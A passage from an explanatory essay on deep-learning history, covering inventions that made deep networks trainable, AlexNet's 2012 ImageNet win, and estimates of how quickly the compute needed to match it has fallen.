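That exception covers MNIST and the postcode digits. Bengio and colleagues call GPUs and large data sets key enablers of deep learning, but they also say pre-training played a historic role in overcoming the belief that deep networks were hard to train, and they credit ReLU with making pre-training unnecessary. The 2010 networks trained well without pre-training or ReLU, so on digits researchers could do without both if they had enough compute and a supply of deformed images. This supports Hinton's remarks to Mitchell but hardly contradicts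 those to WIRED, because he had already made an exception for handwriting.

There are two other reasons to be careful about generalising from digits. In the 1989 postcode work, contractors for the US Postal Service had already found the postcode on the envelope and made a first separation of its digits. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes some of those steps as very hard tasks in themselves. The network also had a good deal of knowledge about the task built into it. The paper's abstract describes its architecture as "highly constrained and specifically designed for the task".

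The Turing Award winners don't agree about what comes next either. In a joint interview with Communications of the ACM, Hinton said that neural networks improve automatically as computers speed up and data sets grow, without anyone writing extra code. The 2010 experiment fits that description fairly well, although Cireşan and colleagues did have to write code for the graphics card. LeCun agreed but found it frustrating when people ask whether scaling current methods is all that machines need to become more intelligent, and said, "We need new paradigms".

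Photographs would be a harder test for the compute explanation, and the evidence from old networks is weaker for them. The 2011 convolutional networks learned from 50,000 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 images in only ten classes. Even with max-pooling and the group's fastest graphics cards, they got almost one image in five wrong.

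## Inventions that made deep networks trainable

Deep networks often do better on unseen examples than shallow ones with the same number of weights, according to Bengio and colleagues. But backpropagation becomes less reliable as a network gets deeper. Between 2006 and 2015 researchers found several ways around this, most of which added almost no compute. All of them count as shifts of the curve. Some lower the error of networks that could already be trained, while others do little for those networks but make deeper ones usable.

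### Why the correction signal vanishes or explodes

Backpropagation sends a correction signal, the gradient, from the output back towards the input. At each layer it multiplies the signal by the weights and by the slope of the non-linearity. The classic non-linearity was the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its slope, σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), has a maximum of 0.25, at x = 0.

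In a chain of ten layers with one neuron each and every weight equal to 1, the training signal that reaches the first layer is at most 0.25¹⁰ of its original size, or about a millionth, so the first weights hardly move. Larger weights can make up for this, but not reliably. With weights of 8, each layer could double the signal, a thousandfold increase over ten layers, and the updates may become so large that training breaks down. Large weights also tend to saturate neurons, meaning that they push a neuron's input far from zero, to where the sigmoid is almost flat (at x = 5, its slope is 0.007).

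In a real layer the signal travels along many paths at once, but the same arithmetic applies. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) points out that if each layer rescales the signal by a factor r, then L layers rescale it by r^L. Over 100 layers, a factor of 0.9 leaves 0.003% of the signal and a factor of 1.1 multiplies it by 14,000. Fleuret's lecture slides, *Parameter initialization*, name ill-conditioned weights and saturated neurons as two causes of exponential vanishing.

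The plain digit networks that Cireşan and colleagues built in 2010 may have been trainable because they used a stretched hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped curve centred on zero. The curve's slope at zero is about 1.1, so the five hidden layers didn't have to shrink the signal.

### Training one layer at a time

Layer-by-layer pretraining, which dates from 2006, avoids sending a signal through many untrained layers. The first layer learns, from unlabelled examples, to produce numbers from which a simple decoder can reconstruct the input. The second layer then does the same with the first layer's output, and so on. After pretraining all the layers, the researcher adds an output layer for the labels and trains the whole network by backpropagation.

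Unsupervised pretraining gave backpropagation a good starting point and let the network learn from unlabelled data when labels were scarce. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, cite earlier experiments in which the benefit didn't disappear as the number of training examples grew. This is evidence against the simplest compute explanation, since more data alone didn't let networks without pretraining catch up.

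Rectified linear units (ReLU) and residual connections later took over the first job, but Bengio and colleagues think the second has proved very important, for example in language processing. In 2014, pretraining still helped on a small data set. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) compares networks on TIMIT, a standard collection of recorded speech. Six-layer networks misidentified 23.4% of the speech sounds without pretraining and 22.4% with it.

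### Better starting weights

Glorot and Bengio wanted to know why ordinary training from random weights did so badly. They trained networks with up to five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on four sets of small images, choosing the learning rate (which sets the size of each weight adjustment) separately for each network. One set, Shapeset, consisted of triangles, parallelograms and ellipses that a computer could draw in unlimited numbers, so overfitting couldn't explain a failure.

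With sigmoids, the outputs of the last hidden layer quickly fell to nearly zero. The neurons there were saturated, and the layers below them stopped learning anything useful. A network with four hidden layers slowly recovered, but one with five never did. The five-layer network got 82.6% of the Shapeset images wrong, compared with 88.9% for guessing among the nine possible answers.

Tanh networks suffered from badly scaled starting weights. Researchers usually drew each weight at random between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of neurons in the previous layer. Such a weight has a variance of 1/(3n). A neuron adds up n weighted inputs, so the variance of the signal falls to about a third at every layer. The same happens to the gradient on its way back. Glorot and Bengio proposed drawing the weights with variance

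Var(w) = 2/(n_in + n_out)

where n_in and n_out are the sizes of the layers on either side. If the two are equal, the variance is 1/n and the signal keeps its size, at least while the neurons stay near the straight middle part of the tanh curve.

This change took no extra compute. In five-layer tanh networks, it cut the error on Shapeset from 27.2% to 15.6%, but on CIFAR-10, the collection of small colour photographs, only from 55.9% to 52.9%. The amount of training data mattered even more. When Glorot and Bengio gave the improved network just 100,000 Shapeset images instead of an endless supply, its error was 50.5%, still lower than a support vector machine's 59.5%.

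He and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, adapted the rule to ReLU. Because ReLU sets negative inputs to zero, it removes half of the signal's mean square at each layer, so the weights need twice the variance to compensate:

Var(w) = 2/n_in

At moderate depth the correction made no real difference. A 14-layer network misclassified 33.8% of ImageNet photographs with the new rule and 33.9% with the old one. At 22 layers both rules still worked, though the network started learning sooner with the new one. At 30 layers the new rule still worked, but the old one made the signal about 33,000 times too small, and training stalled and didn't recover with more time.

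This is a clear example of an invention that only extends the range of depths at which networks can be trained. The extra depth didn't help at first. The 30-layer network trained, but it got 38.6% of the photographs wrong, more than the 14-layer one did.

### Rectified linear units

ReLU has a slope of 1 for every positive input, so it doesn't shrink gradients as they pass back through active neurons. Neurons with negative inputs pass no gradient back.

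The AlexNet paper compared two equivalent four-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one with ReLU and one with tanh. The ReLU network reached a training error of 25% six times faster. The experiment measured only training error, at one target and for one network size, so it can't show whether the speedup grows with compute. Faster training also doesn't necessarily lead to a lower final error. When Karpathy made a similar change to his digit reader, test accuracy hardly changed.

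ReLU's effect on the need for pretraining may have mattered more. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) describes its results as a milestone in closing the gap between networks with and without pretraining. Bengio and colleagues call it an "unexpected and pleasant surprise" that deep networks with ReLU could do without pretraining, and they still describe ReLU's success as mysterious.

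### Dropout

Dropout deals with overfitting rather than vanishing gradients. Hinton's group proposed it in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012). Each time the network processes a training example, the program keeps each neuron with probability p, usually 0.5 for hidden neurons, and switches off the rest. No neuron can then rely on particular others to correct its mistakes. During testing, the program uses all the neurons and multiplies their outgoing weights by p, so that the next layer receives the same input on average as it did in training.

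Srivastava and colleagues tested dropout on the MNIST digits with one fixed network design. The best network without dropout, which had a limit on the size of its weights, had an error of 1.35%. Adding dropout reduced this to 1.05%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, dropout cut the error from 43.5% to 37.2%. The gain was smaller on a set of about 200,000 newswire articles, where the error fell from 31.1% to 29.6%. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that overfitting wasn't a serious problem with so many examples.

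A network with dropout typically takes two to three times as long to train as the same network without it. Srivastava and colleagues also advise making each layer at least 1/p times as wide to make up for the dropped neurons. At p = 0.5, that doubles the width and quadruples the number of weights between hidden layers. Together, the longer training and wider layers could require around ten times the compute.

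On a fixed data set, an ordinary network is ahead of one with dropout at first, because it trains faster. Then the ordinary network starts to overfit, and the dropout network overtakes it. How much dropout helps depends on the amount of data. When Srivastava and colleagues varied the number of MNIST images, dropout gave no improvement with 100 or 500 images. With more images, the gain rose to a peak and then declined.

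Dropout can be seen as a way to use extra compute to make up for missing data. This was useful in 2012, when graphics cards were getting faster but the ImageNet contest supplied only 1.2 million training photographs. Dropout should gradually become useless if data grows along with compute, as researchers normally assume when they plot scaling curves. A language model that reads most of its text only once, for example, has little opportunity to overfit.

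### Batch normalization

During training, a network usually processes a small batch of examples before each adjustment of its weights. Batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced, uses the batch to rescale the input x of each non-linearity:

x̂ = (x − μ)/√v

y = γx̂ + β

Here μ and v are the mean and variance of x over the batch. The network learns γ and β along with its weights, so it can undo the rescaling where that helps. After training, fixed averages replace the batch mean and variance.

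If all the weights going into a neuron become ten times larger, then x, μ and √v do too, and x̂ stays the same. So badly scaled weights cannot make the signal shrink or grow from layer to layer. Batch normalization prevents this throughout training, not only at the start as careful starting weights do.

Ioffe and Szegedy tested batch normalization on a version of Inception, Google's ImageNet network. The original needed 31 million training steps to reach its best accuracy of 72.2%. With normalization alone, the network matched that accuracy in 13.3 million steps, 2.3 times fewer. The headline result was 2.1 million steps, 14 times fewer than the original, but to get there they also raised the learning rate fivefold, lowered it faster during training, removed dropout, weakened another guard against overfitting, shuffled the examples more thoroughly and distorted the images less.

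Normalization deserves credit for more than the factor of 2.3, however. The original network's weights grew to infinity when it was trained at five times the learning rate, so the saving from faster learning depended on normalization. Better shuffling might have helped the old network too. The choice of target also favors the new method, because the old network's accuracy rose slowly near its maximum, and a slightly lower target would probably have given a smaller ratio.

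Normalization improved accuracy as well as speed. With a learning rate 30 times the original, the normalized network reached 74.8%, which the original network never did. All these results are for one size of network, so they show that the curve dropped at that size but not whether it became steeper.

### Residual connections

By 2015, better starting weights and normalization had largely solved the problem of vanishing gradients in networks with tens of layers, but deeper networks still did worse. The Microsoft team had run into this problem with its 30-layer network and investigated it in a second paper, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). The team compared plain networks of 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10. The 56-layer network made more mistakes on both the test images and the training images, so overfitting couldn't be the reason.

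In principle a deeper network should never do worse on its training images. It could copy the layers of the shallower one and let the additional layers pass their input on unchanged. Gradient descent evidently failed to find such a solution. He and colleagues made it easy to find by adding the input of every two or three layers to their output:

y = F(x) + x

F stands for whatever those layers compute. To pass the input on unchanged, the network now only has to push the weights in F towards zero. The addition takes almost no compute and no extra weights, which makes for an unusually fair comparison. These are the error rates for ImageNet photographs:

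| Layers | Plain network | With residual connections |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

At 18 layers, residual connections sped up early training but made no difference to the final accuracy. At 34 layers, they removed an eighth of the mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the error fell steadily from 8.75% with 20 layers to 6.43% with 110. A 110-layer network without the connections got more than 60% wrong. With 1,202 layers, the residual network learned its training images almost perfectly, but its test error rose to 7.93%, which He and colleagues attributed to overfitting.

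He and colleagues think vanishing gradients are unlikely to be the reason deep plain networks are hard to train, even though residual connections would counter them. The slope of F(x) + x is F′(x) + 1, so part of the signal always travels back undiminished. But their plain networks already used batch normalization, and they checked that the gradients had a healthy size. They suspect instead that deep plain networks learn exponentially slowly, and they left the cause for later work.

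The plain networks are also a direct test of the compute explanation. Going from 18 to 34 layers doubled the arithmetic per image but increased the error, and training for three times as many steps didn't fix the problem. Adding compute by making plain networks deeper had stopped reducing their error.

Researchers without residual connections could still have made progress with more compute, but they would have needed a lot of it. In their earlier paper, He and colleagues had widened a 22-layer network that had neither normalization nor residual connections. With 2.3 times the arithmetic, its error fell from 22.9% to 21.6%. By the contest's more lenient measure, which counts an answer as wrong only if the right label isn't among the network's top five guesses, the wide network had an error of 5.71%. A 34-layer residual network matched that exactly with about a fifteenth of the arithmetic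 per image. It may have needed 50% more passes through the training set, which would make the compute-equivalent gain roughly 10. Normalization and a leaner design also contributed to that gain.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found a similar pattern when they retrained well-known networks. A 50-layer residual network was more accurate than VGG-11, a plain 11-layer design from 2014, at every amount of training compute. They list normalization and residual connections among the causes of a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet. So together these inventions reduced error at a given amount of compute, even where the old networks trained well. It is unknown whether any of them raised the scaling exponent, because the original experiments covered too few sizes to fit one.

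### Taking the inventions out again

An invention can help a great deal without being necessary, since something else might have done the same job. One way to test whether an invention is necessary is to remove it from a working system and see whether anything can replace it.

Ioffe and Szegedy's experiments are nearly a complete test of this kind for two of the inventions. The table gives Inception's best accuracy on ImageNet, where random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. The normalized versions also use the fivefold learning rate and the other changes.

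| Non-linearity | With batch normalization | Without |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 73.0% | 72.2% |
| Sigmoid | 69.8% | 0.1% at most |

When the network had both ReLU and normalization, going back to the sigmoid worsened the result by about three percentage points, while removing normalization instead worsened it by less than one. With both changes, the network learned nothing, so this network needed either ReLU or normalization to train.

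Most of the other inventions also became unnecessary. Layer-by-layer pretraining went out of use for image recognition once researchers had better starting weights, ReLU and more labelled data. In 2014 the VGG team still trained a shallower network first and used its weights to start the deeper ones, but the Microsoft team's starting weights removed the need for this. Dropout turned out to be optional. Ioffe and Szegedy removed it, and He and colleagues left it out of their residual networks.

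In February 2015, two teams reported ImageNet results that served as a natural experiment on batch normalization. Google's six normalized networks together had an error of 4.82% by the five-guess measure. Microsoft's six, which relied instead on better starting weights and a modified ReLU, had 4.94%. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) proposed a way to normalize without batch statistics, which are poor estimates early in training and can't be used with batches of one.

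Later researchers removed normalization altogether. Fixup, from 2019, shrinks the starting weights inside each residual block according to the network's depth. Fixup networks matched normalized ones when given some extra protection against overfitting. In 2021, DeepMind's NFNets matched normalized networks on a much larger scale, using a rule that limits each update in proportion to the size of the weights it changes. In 2025, researchers replaced layer normalization, the version that transformers use, with a simple tanh-like function, and the results were as good or better in most of their tests.

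Residual connections have been harder to do without. Fixup, NFNets and the transformers of 2025 all kept them. But another group developed a rival in the same year, highway networks, which also let the signal skip layers, but through gates that the network learns to open and close. Kaiming He and colleagues list a 19-layer highway network with an error of 7.54% on CIFAR-10, about the same as their own 32-layer network, but with five times as many weights. They add that highway networks hadn't shown gains from depths of over 100 layers.

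The people who built Fixup and NFNets had years of research on batch normalization and knew what a substitute had to do. Their success proves that other solutions existed, but not that anyone would have found one in 2015. The two results of February 2015 are better evidence on that point because neither team had the other's method to copy.

There is therefore much stronger evidence that deep networks needed some such invention than that they needed any particular one. When researchers left out all the remedies, deep networks failed and longer training didn't fix them, but when researchers left out only one, another could usually compensate for it.

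This makes it hard to measure how much any single invention contributed. Batch normalization added almost 70 percentage points in the bottom row of the table but 0.8 in the top row. Researchers who remove inventions one at a time from a modern network will tend to find that each contributed little, while those who add them one at a time to an old network may attribute nearly all the improvement to the first one that works.

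## AlexNet's 2012 win and the falling compute needed to match it

AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet contest is probably the best-documented case of learned methods overtaking engineered ones. The network combined two recent inventions, ReLU and dropout, with a thousand times as many weights as LeCun's 1998 network. It also became the starting point for a widely cited measurement of how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a fixed result.

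### The crossover

ImageNet contains more than 14 million photographs in over 20,000 categories, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The contest used about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories. Every team trained on the same photographs, and the organizers scored the entries on a separate set. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organizers' account, explains that the official score allowed five guesses per photograph because each photograph had only one label, and a picture labelled "strawberry" might also show an apple. Scoring with a single guess ranked the teams in the same order.

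| Year | Team | Method | Five-guess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners (winner) | SIFT and other hand-designed measurements, support vector machine | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox (winner) | Fisher vectors, support vector machines | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Tokyo (runner-up) | Fisher vectors, simple linear classifier | 26.2% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (winner) | AlexNet | 16.4% |

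A Fisher vector is a long list of numbers that describes how the local measurements in one photograph differ from those in a typical photograph. Like SIFT, it is calculated with a human-designed formula.

AlexNet's usually quoted error rate of 15.3% comes from entries that the Toronto team trained with extra ImageNet photographs. With only the contest's own data, its lead over the runner-up was 9.8 percentage points rather than 10.9. AlexNet also won the contest's other task, drawing a box around the object, with an error rate of 34.2% against the runner-up's 50.0%.

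The engineered methods had meanwhile stopped improving. The best of them in 2012 did slightly worse than the 2011 winner, and the Xerox team's error fell from 33.6% to 25.8% and then rose to 27.1%. The organizers changed some of the categories between years, so the small differences don't mean much. But Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, also tested AlexNet on the 2010 photographs, which it got wrong 17.0% of the time, compared with 28.2% for that year's winner and 25.7% for the best engineered system published since.

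The contest attracted 24 teams in 2013, more than in the three previous years combined, and the vast majority used convolutional networks. The winning error rate fell to 11.7% that year and 6.7% in 2014. It reached 3.57% in 2015, below a trained person's error rate of roughly 5%, and 2.25% in 2017, when the organizers retired the task.

### What AlexNet was made of

AlexNet had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. It was too big for the memory of one graphics card, so the Toronto team split the neurons evenly between two gaming cards, which exchanged results only at certain layers. The team trained the network for five to six days, making about 90 passes through the photographs.

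Much of AlexNet's method was old. Convolution and backpropagation dated from the 1980s, and researchers had trained digit recognizers on shifted images for years. Cireşan and colleagues had trained convolutional networks with max-pooling on graphics cards in 2011. ReLU was a few years old. Dropout was new, as was a simple form of normalization that damps a neuron's output when related neurons at the same position respond strongly. The biggest difference from 2011 was the data. ImageNet supplied 24 times as many images as the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, at a much higher resolution.

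Krizhevsky and colleagues measured what several of the parts contributed. The table gives the fall in error in percentage points.

| Part | One guess | Five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Two cards, compared with one card and about half as many filters | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Normalization of related neurons | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Pooling over overlapping patches | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Random changes of colour in the training images | over 1 | not given |

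Removing any one of AlexNet's middle layers raised its top-1 error by about two percentage points. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks cut the top-5 error from 18.2% to 16.4%.

None of these parts explains the win. A single AlexNet was eight points ahead of the runner-up, and the three parts with a measured effect on five-guess error account for 2.7 points in a simple sum. AlexNet would very likely have won without any of the three. It would probably have won on one graphics card, too, since the halved network lost only 1.2 points. The Toronto team needed far more compute than anyone had in 1998, but it apparently could have won with less than it had in 2012.

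AlexNet's published ablations don't cover its two most famous techniques, dropout and ReLU. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that the network overfitted badly without dropout, and also without the shifted and mirrored images, but they don't give error rates for either case. Their only measurement for ReLU is a sixfold training speedup for a small network on CIFAR-10, though they add that they couldn't have experimented with networks as large as AlexNet using the older non-linearities. If the speedup were the same on ImageNet, one training run without ReLU would have taken about a month instead of less than a week. Designing a network takes many runs, so ReLU may have mattered mainly because it made trial and error practical, which a computer six times as fast would also have done.

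Overfitting was a serious danger because the network had about 50 weights for every training image. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected that they could improve their results simply by waiting for faster graphics cards and larger data sets, a view close to the compute explanation.

### Measuring the compute needed to match it

Hernandez and Brown, who worked at OpenAI, asked how much less compute later networks needed to match AlexNet. They held performance fixed because gains in accuracy are hard to compare. They point out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%.

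Hernandez and Brown set the target at 79.1% of photographs right within five guesses, the accuracy of a standard re-implementation of AlexNet. The figure in the original paper is about four points higher, partly because the Toronto team averaged the network's answers over ten crops of each photograph, while Hernandez and Brown used one. They trained public re-implementations of 15 networks, including AlexNet, mostly with the suggested settings, and recorded how many passes through the training set (epochs) each needed to reach the target. For a sixteenth network, EfficientNet, they used figures supplied by its developers.

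The compute for each network follows from

training compute = 3 × FLOP per image × images per pass × number of passes

Training compute is the number of operations per image, times the number of images processed, times 3 to cover the forward and backward sweeps. AlexNet used 0.77 billion operations per image and 90 passes over 1.28 million images, for a total of 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, used 0.39 billion operations per image and needed only 4 passes to match AlexNet, for a total of 6.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Dividing the first total by the second gives the headline result, a compute-equivalent gain of 44.

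In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimate that training AlexNet took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, nearly twice Hernandez and Brown's figure. The figures differ probably because Hernandez and Brown's software counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. This doesn't affect the gain as long as the software counts every network the same way.

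These networks each held the record for the lowest compute needed to match AlexNet. The middle columns split each saving into two factors, the reduction in passes and the reduction in compute per pass. Multiplying them gives the last column, apart from rounding.

| Network | Date | Saving from fewer passes | Saving per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
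| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

Two networks can match AlexNet with similar total compute but save that compute in very different ways. GoogLeNet, Google's winning entry of 2014, did 2.6 times as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet, but it learned so much faster from each image that it needed less compute overall. ShuffleNet reduced the arithmetic per image, while EfficientNet saved compute mostly by learning faster.

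Over the whole period, the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy halved about every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown report that most researchers found the gains surprisingly large and regular.

Some newer networks needed more compute than AlexNet to reach the target, with VGG-11 using 1.4 times as much and a wide residual network 1.2 times as much. ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network that was a landmark for accuracy, reduced the compute only by a factor of 2.2. All three were designed for the highest accuracy, rather than to reach 79.1% with little compute. MobileNet and ShuffleNet, which hold three of the five later records, are compact designs for phones. The 44-fold gain therefore applies to the best available network for reaching a modest accuracy with little compute, and a typical network of 2019 would show a smaller gain.

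### Where the saving came from

Hernandez and Brown credit five improvements for the fall in compute, including sparsity, batch normalization and residual connections. Sparsity means leaving out most of the possible connections between neurons, so that the network does less arithmetic. It was the main idea behind GoogLeNet, and ShuffleNet took it further. GoogLeNet matched AlexNet with 4.3 times less compute, and Hernandez and Brown argue that sparsity deserves credit for at least that much. ShuffleNet v2 needed 25 times less compute than AlexNet, which leaves a factor of at most 5.8 for batch normalization and residual connections together.

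The fourth improvement is choosing a suitable size. Making ResNet-50 shallower and narrower and giving it smaller images cut the compute it needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy by a factor of 2.1. The fifth is architecture search, in which a program tries out many network designs. EfficientNet came from such a search and reached AlexNet's accuracy with less compute than ShuffleNet v2, by a factor of 1.8.

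Hernandez and Brown acknowledge that this breakdown is rough. A thorough study would have removed each feature from each network in turn. They ran a few such tests but relied mostly on which features the original developers credited, and developers have an incentive to stress whatever is new. They also tried several times to train a ShuffleNet without batch normalization, but it never learned anything, so that test would give normalization all of the credit.

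The factor for size also differs in kind. A network of the wrong size for the job lies above its own scaling curve, so shrinking ResNet-50 moves it down onto the curve without shifting the curve itself. EfficientNet did contribute a rule for adjusting depth, width and image size together, and found that it could save a factor of 5 or more over cruder ways of enlarging a network.

The 44-fold gain also leaves out the compute used in architecture search, which trains many networks and keeps one, because the formula counts only the final training run. Some other inventions reduce the compute needed for development by letting a network train well under a wider range of settings. Hernandez and Brown didn't try to measure either effect.

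### How firm is the number?

The 44-fold gain depends on when AlexNet's developers stopped training. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data and then hardly improved. If training had ended there, the gain would have been 30-fold. AlexNet's compute total includes that slow final stretch, while a better network reaches the same accuracy early in its training, when its accuracy is still rising steeply.

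The settings of the newer networks matter more. Programmers usually lower the learning rate during training, and the standard recipe cut it tenfold after every 30 passes. With that recipe, many of the newer networks reached the target on pass 31, just after the first cut. Hernandez and Brown then replaced these sudden cuts with a smooth decline for every network except AlexNet. Final accuracy hardly changed, but measured efficiency often rose by a factor of 2 to 4.

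GoogLeNet shows how much this could affect the measured gain. With the smooth decline, it reached the target in 8 passes. A network with the same arithmetic per image that took 31 passes would show a gain of 1.1, or almost none. The effect is smaller for ShuffleNet v2, whose gain would fall from 25 to 11 if it too had needed 31 passes and AlexNet had stopped at 62. EfficientNet's developers also ran it specially for the comparison, with a warm-up (an opening phase in which the learning rate rises gradually) of one pass instead of the usual five, and it reached the target on pass 4.

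The number may also be too low. Apart from these changes, the newer networks ran with settings meant for high final accuracy, and tuning them for AlexNet's level could only have improved their results. Hernandez and Brown also believe their copy of AlexNet started from better weights than the original. They list two further omissions, less precise arithmetic and better use of the graphics card, but neither reduces the number of operations.

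The corrections that lower the estimate seem better supported than those that raise it, because Hernandez and Brown measured the effects that lower it but only argued for those that raise it. Even the low estimate for ShuffleNet v2 is an 11-fold gain in six years, which means the compute needed halved every 21 months.

### Easier and harder targets

Hernandez and Brown worried that the rate might depend on the target, so they also tried ResNet-50's 92.9% accuracy. EfficientNet-b1 reached it with a tenth of the compute. They give a halving time of 17 months, which they found surprisingly close to the 16 months for AlexNet's level.

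The agreement may be accidental. OpenAI's web page on the study dates ResNet-50 to January 2015, but the paper that introduced it came out in December of that year. Counting from December, a tenfold reduction by May 2019 means the compute needed halved about every 12 or 13 months. The same page lists 17 units of compute for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-b1, which would be a 23-fold reduction. But the 0.75 seems to omit the factor of 3 for the two sweeps, and including it makes the reduction about eightfold. Given these discrepancies, the comparison can't show that the rate is the same for both targets.

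Erdil and Besiroglu argue against measuring the importance of better methods by a single performance target. Better methods look unimportant if the target is easy, because an old method can reach it with a little more compute, but they look all-important if the target is so hard that the old method would need vastly more compute or might never reach it. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to published ImageNet results, allowing one guess per photograph, and used it to estimate how quickly the compute needed to reach different targets halved.

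| Target accuracy (one guess) | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

Taken literally, the last row means that the compute needed for 88% accuracy fell about 250,000-fold in a single year, which is not a realistic measure of the pace of research. The figure is so large because, in their model, the training data sets a ceiling on accuracy, however much compute is used. Their central estimates put this ceiling at about 86% for 2012 methods trained on the 1.28 million contest photographs. Near a ceiling, a tiny improvement in method replaces an enormous amount of compute. This gain grows without limit as accuracy approaches the ceiling, as it also does when two methods differ in their irreducible loss.

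The table weakens Hernandez and Brown's result less than it seems to. The halving time changes by only a month between 60% and 80% accuracy, and AlexNet, which got about 63% right with one guess, falls within that stable part of the range. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate an overall halving time of nine months, and they give the low target as one reason why Hernandez and Brown found 16. But their own figure for 60% is 7.7 months, so the target can't explain much of the difference.

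Their second explanation is that re-implementing old networks with modern software gives those networks benefits they didn't originally have. That is plausible for AlexNet's better starting weights. Faster libraries are a weaker example, since they don't reduce the number of operations. The two results also may not conflict, because Erdil and Besiroglu's 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 25 months, and 16 months is well inside it.

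### The saving in getting there first

The measurement begins with AlexNet, so it leaves out any compute that AlexNet itself saved. No earlier system had reached AlexNet's accuracy, so there is no earlier training run to compare it with. Hernandez and Brown think the missing part is probably larger than the part they measured. OpenAI's page on the study suggests that when a capability is new, breakthroughs may have cut the resources required "from totally infeasible to merely high".

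Hernandez and Brown use Go as an example. DQN was a 2013 DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games. They estimate that simply scaling it up to play Go could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players. They suggest that new capabilities of this kind may represent an efficiency gain of 100-fold or more. They add that the gain is astronomical if the comparison goes back far enough that brute-force search is the only available method.

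This argument is a poor way to divide up credit because the answer depends entirely on the reference method. Measured in compute, AlexNet's gain over SIFT and Fisher vectors may be infinite, because more training compute did little for those systems. The gain might be quite small over LeCun's 1998 network, if that network were enlarged to AlexNet's size and trained on the same photographs. The second comparison would test the compute explanation, but the 2012 ablations are far from enough to settle it, because they include no ImageNet result without ReLU and no error rate without dropout.

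Hernandez and Brown propose estimating such gains by training the old method at several sizes, fitting its scaling curve and extrapolating to the new result. This would work best when the old method still improves steadily with compute, and worst when it has nearly stopped improving, because the estimate would then be too large to mean much.

AlexNet already used ReLU and dropout, so the 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match it excludes any contribution they made to learned systems overtaking engineered ones.

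### Later records

To keep the record up to date, OpenAI invited researchers to submit improvements to a public table, *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), where "SOTA" stands for "state of the art". The table last changed on 1 June 2020, and EfficientNet is still its latest entry for images.

Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench* was a contest to train a model to about ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet in the least time or for the least money. Hernandez and Brown report that the cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, in less than a year. Much of the drop came from cheaper cloud computing and from programs that used the chips more fully, so it doesn't show how much FLOP was saved. The organizers stopped taking submissions in March 2020 and moved to a broader benchmark, MLPerf.

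Interest has faded partly because AlexNet's accuracy is now too easy to match. R&D World reports that by late 2024 the best one-guess accuracy on ImageNet was 91.5%, compared with AlexNet's 63%.

The closest thing to a continuing record of this decline uses CIFAR-10. The programmer Keller Jordan's *CIFAR-10 Airbench* lists a network that reaches 96% accuracy with 3.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, while the usual way of training an 18-layer residual network takes 32.3 × 10¹⁵, about ten times as much. The residual network's design dates from 2015, and Jordan's timings use software from 2024. A tenfold saving over those nine years would mean that the compute needed halved about every 32 months, half as fast as on ImageNet before 2019. This rate is only a rough guide, because the slower network is a common laboratory baseline and not the most efficient one from 2015.

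Jordan's page also shows that the compute needed depends strongly on the target accuracy, even for closely related methods. Another of the networks reaches 94% with 0.29 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so cutting the error from 6% to 4% takes nearly 11 times the compute.

Researchers still rely on old measurements because there are no newer ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) takes its rate for computer vision from Erdil and Besiroglu's nine-month figure. In their work on benchmark scores, Ho and colleagues apply the fixed-target method to language models, looking for newer models that match an older model's general capability with less compute. They warn that the method can give badly wrong results over short periods. If two matching models come out a month apart and the newer one used a fifth of the older one's compute, the implied rate is 5¹², or about 240 million-fold,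 a year.

### Cheaper hardware or bigger budgets?

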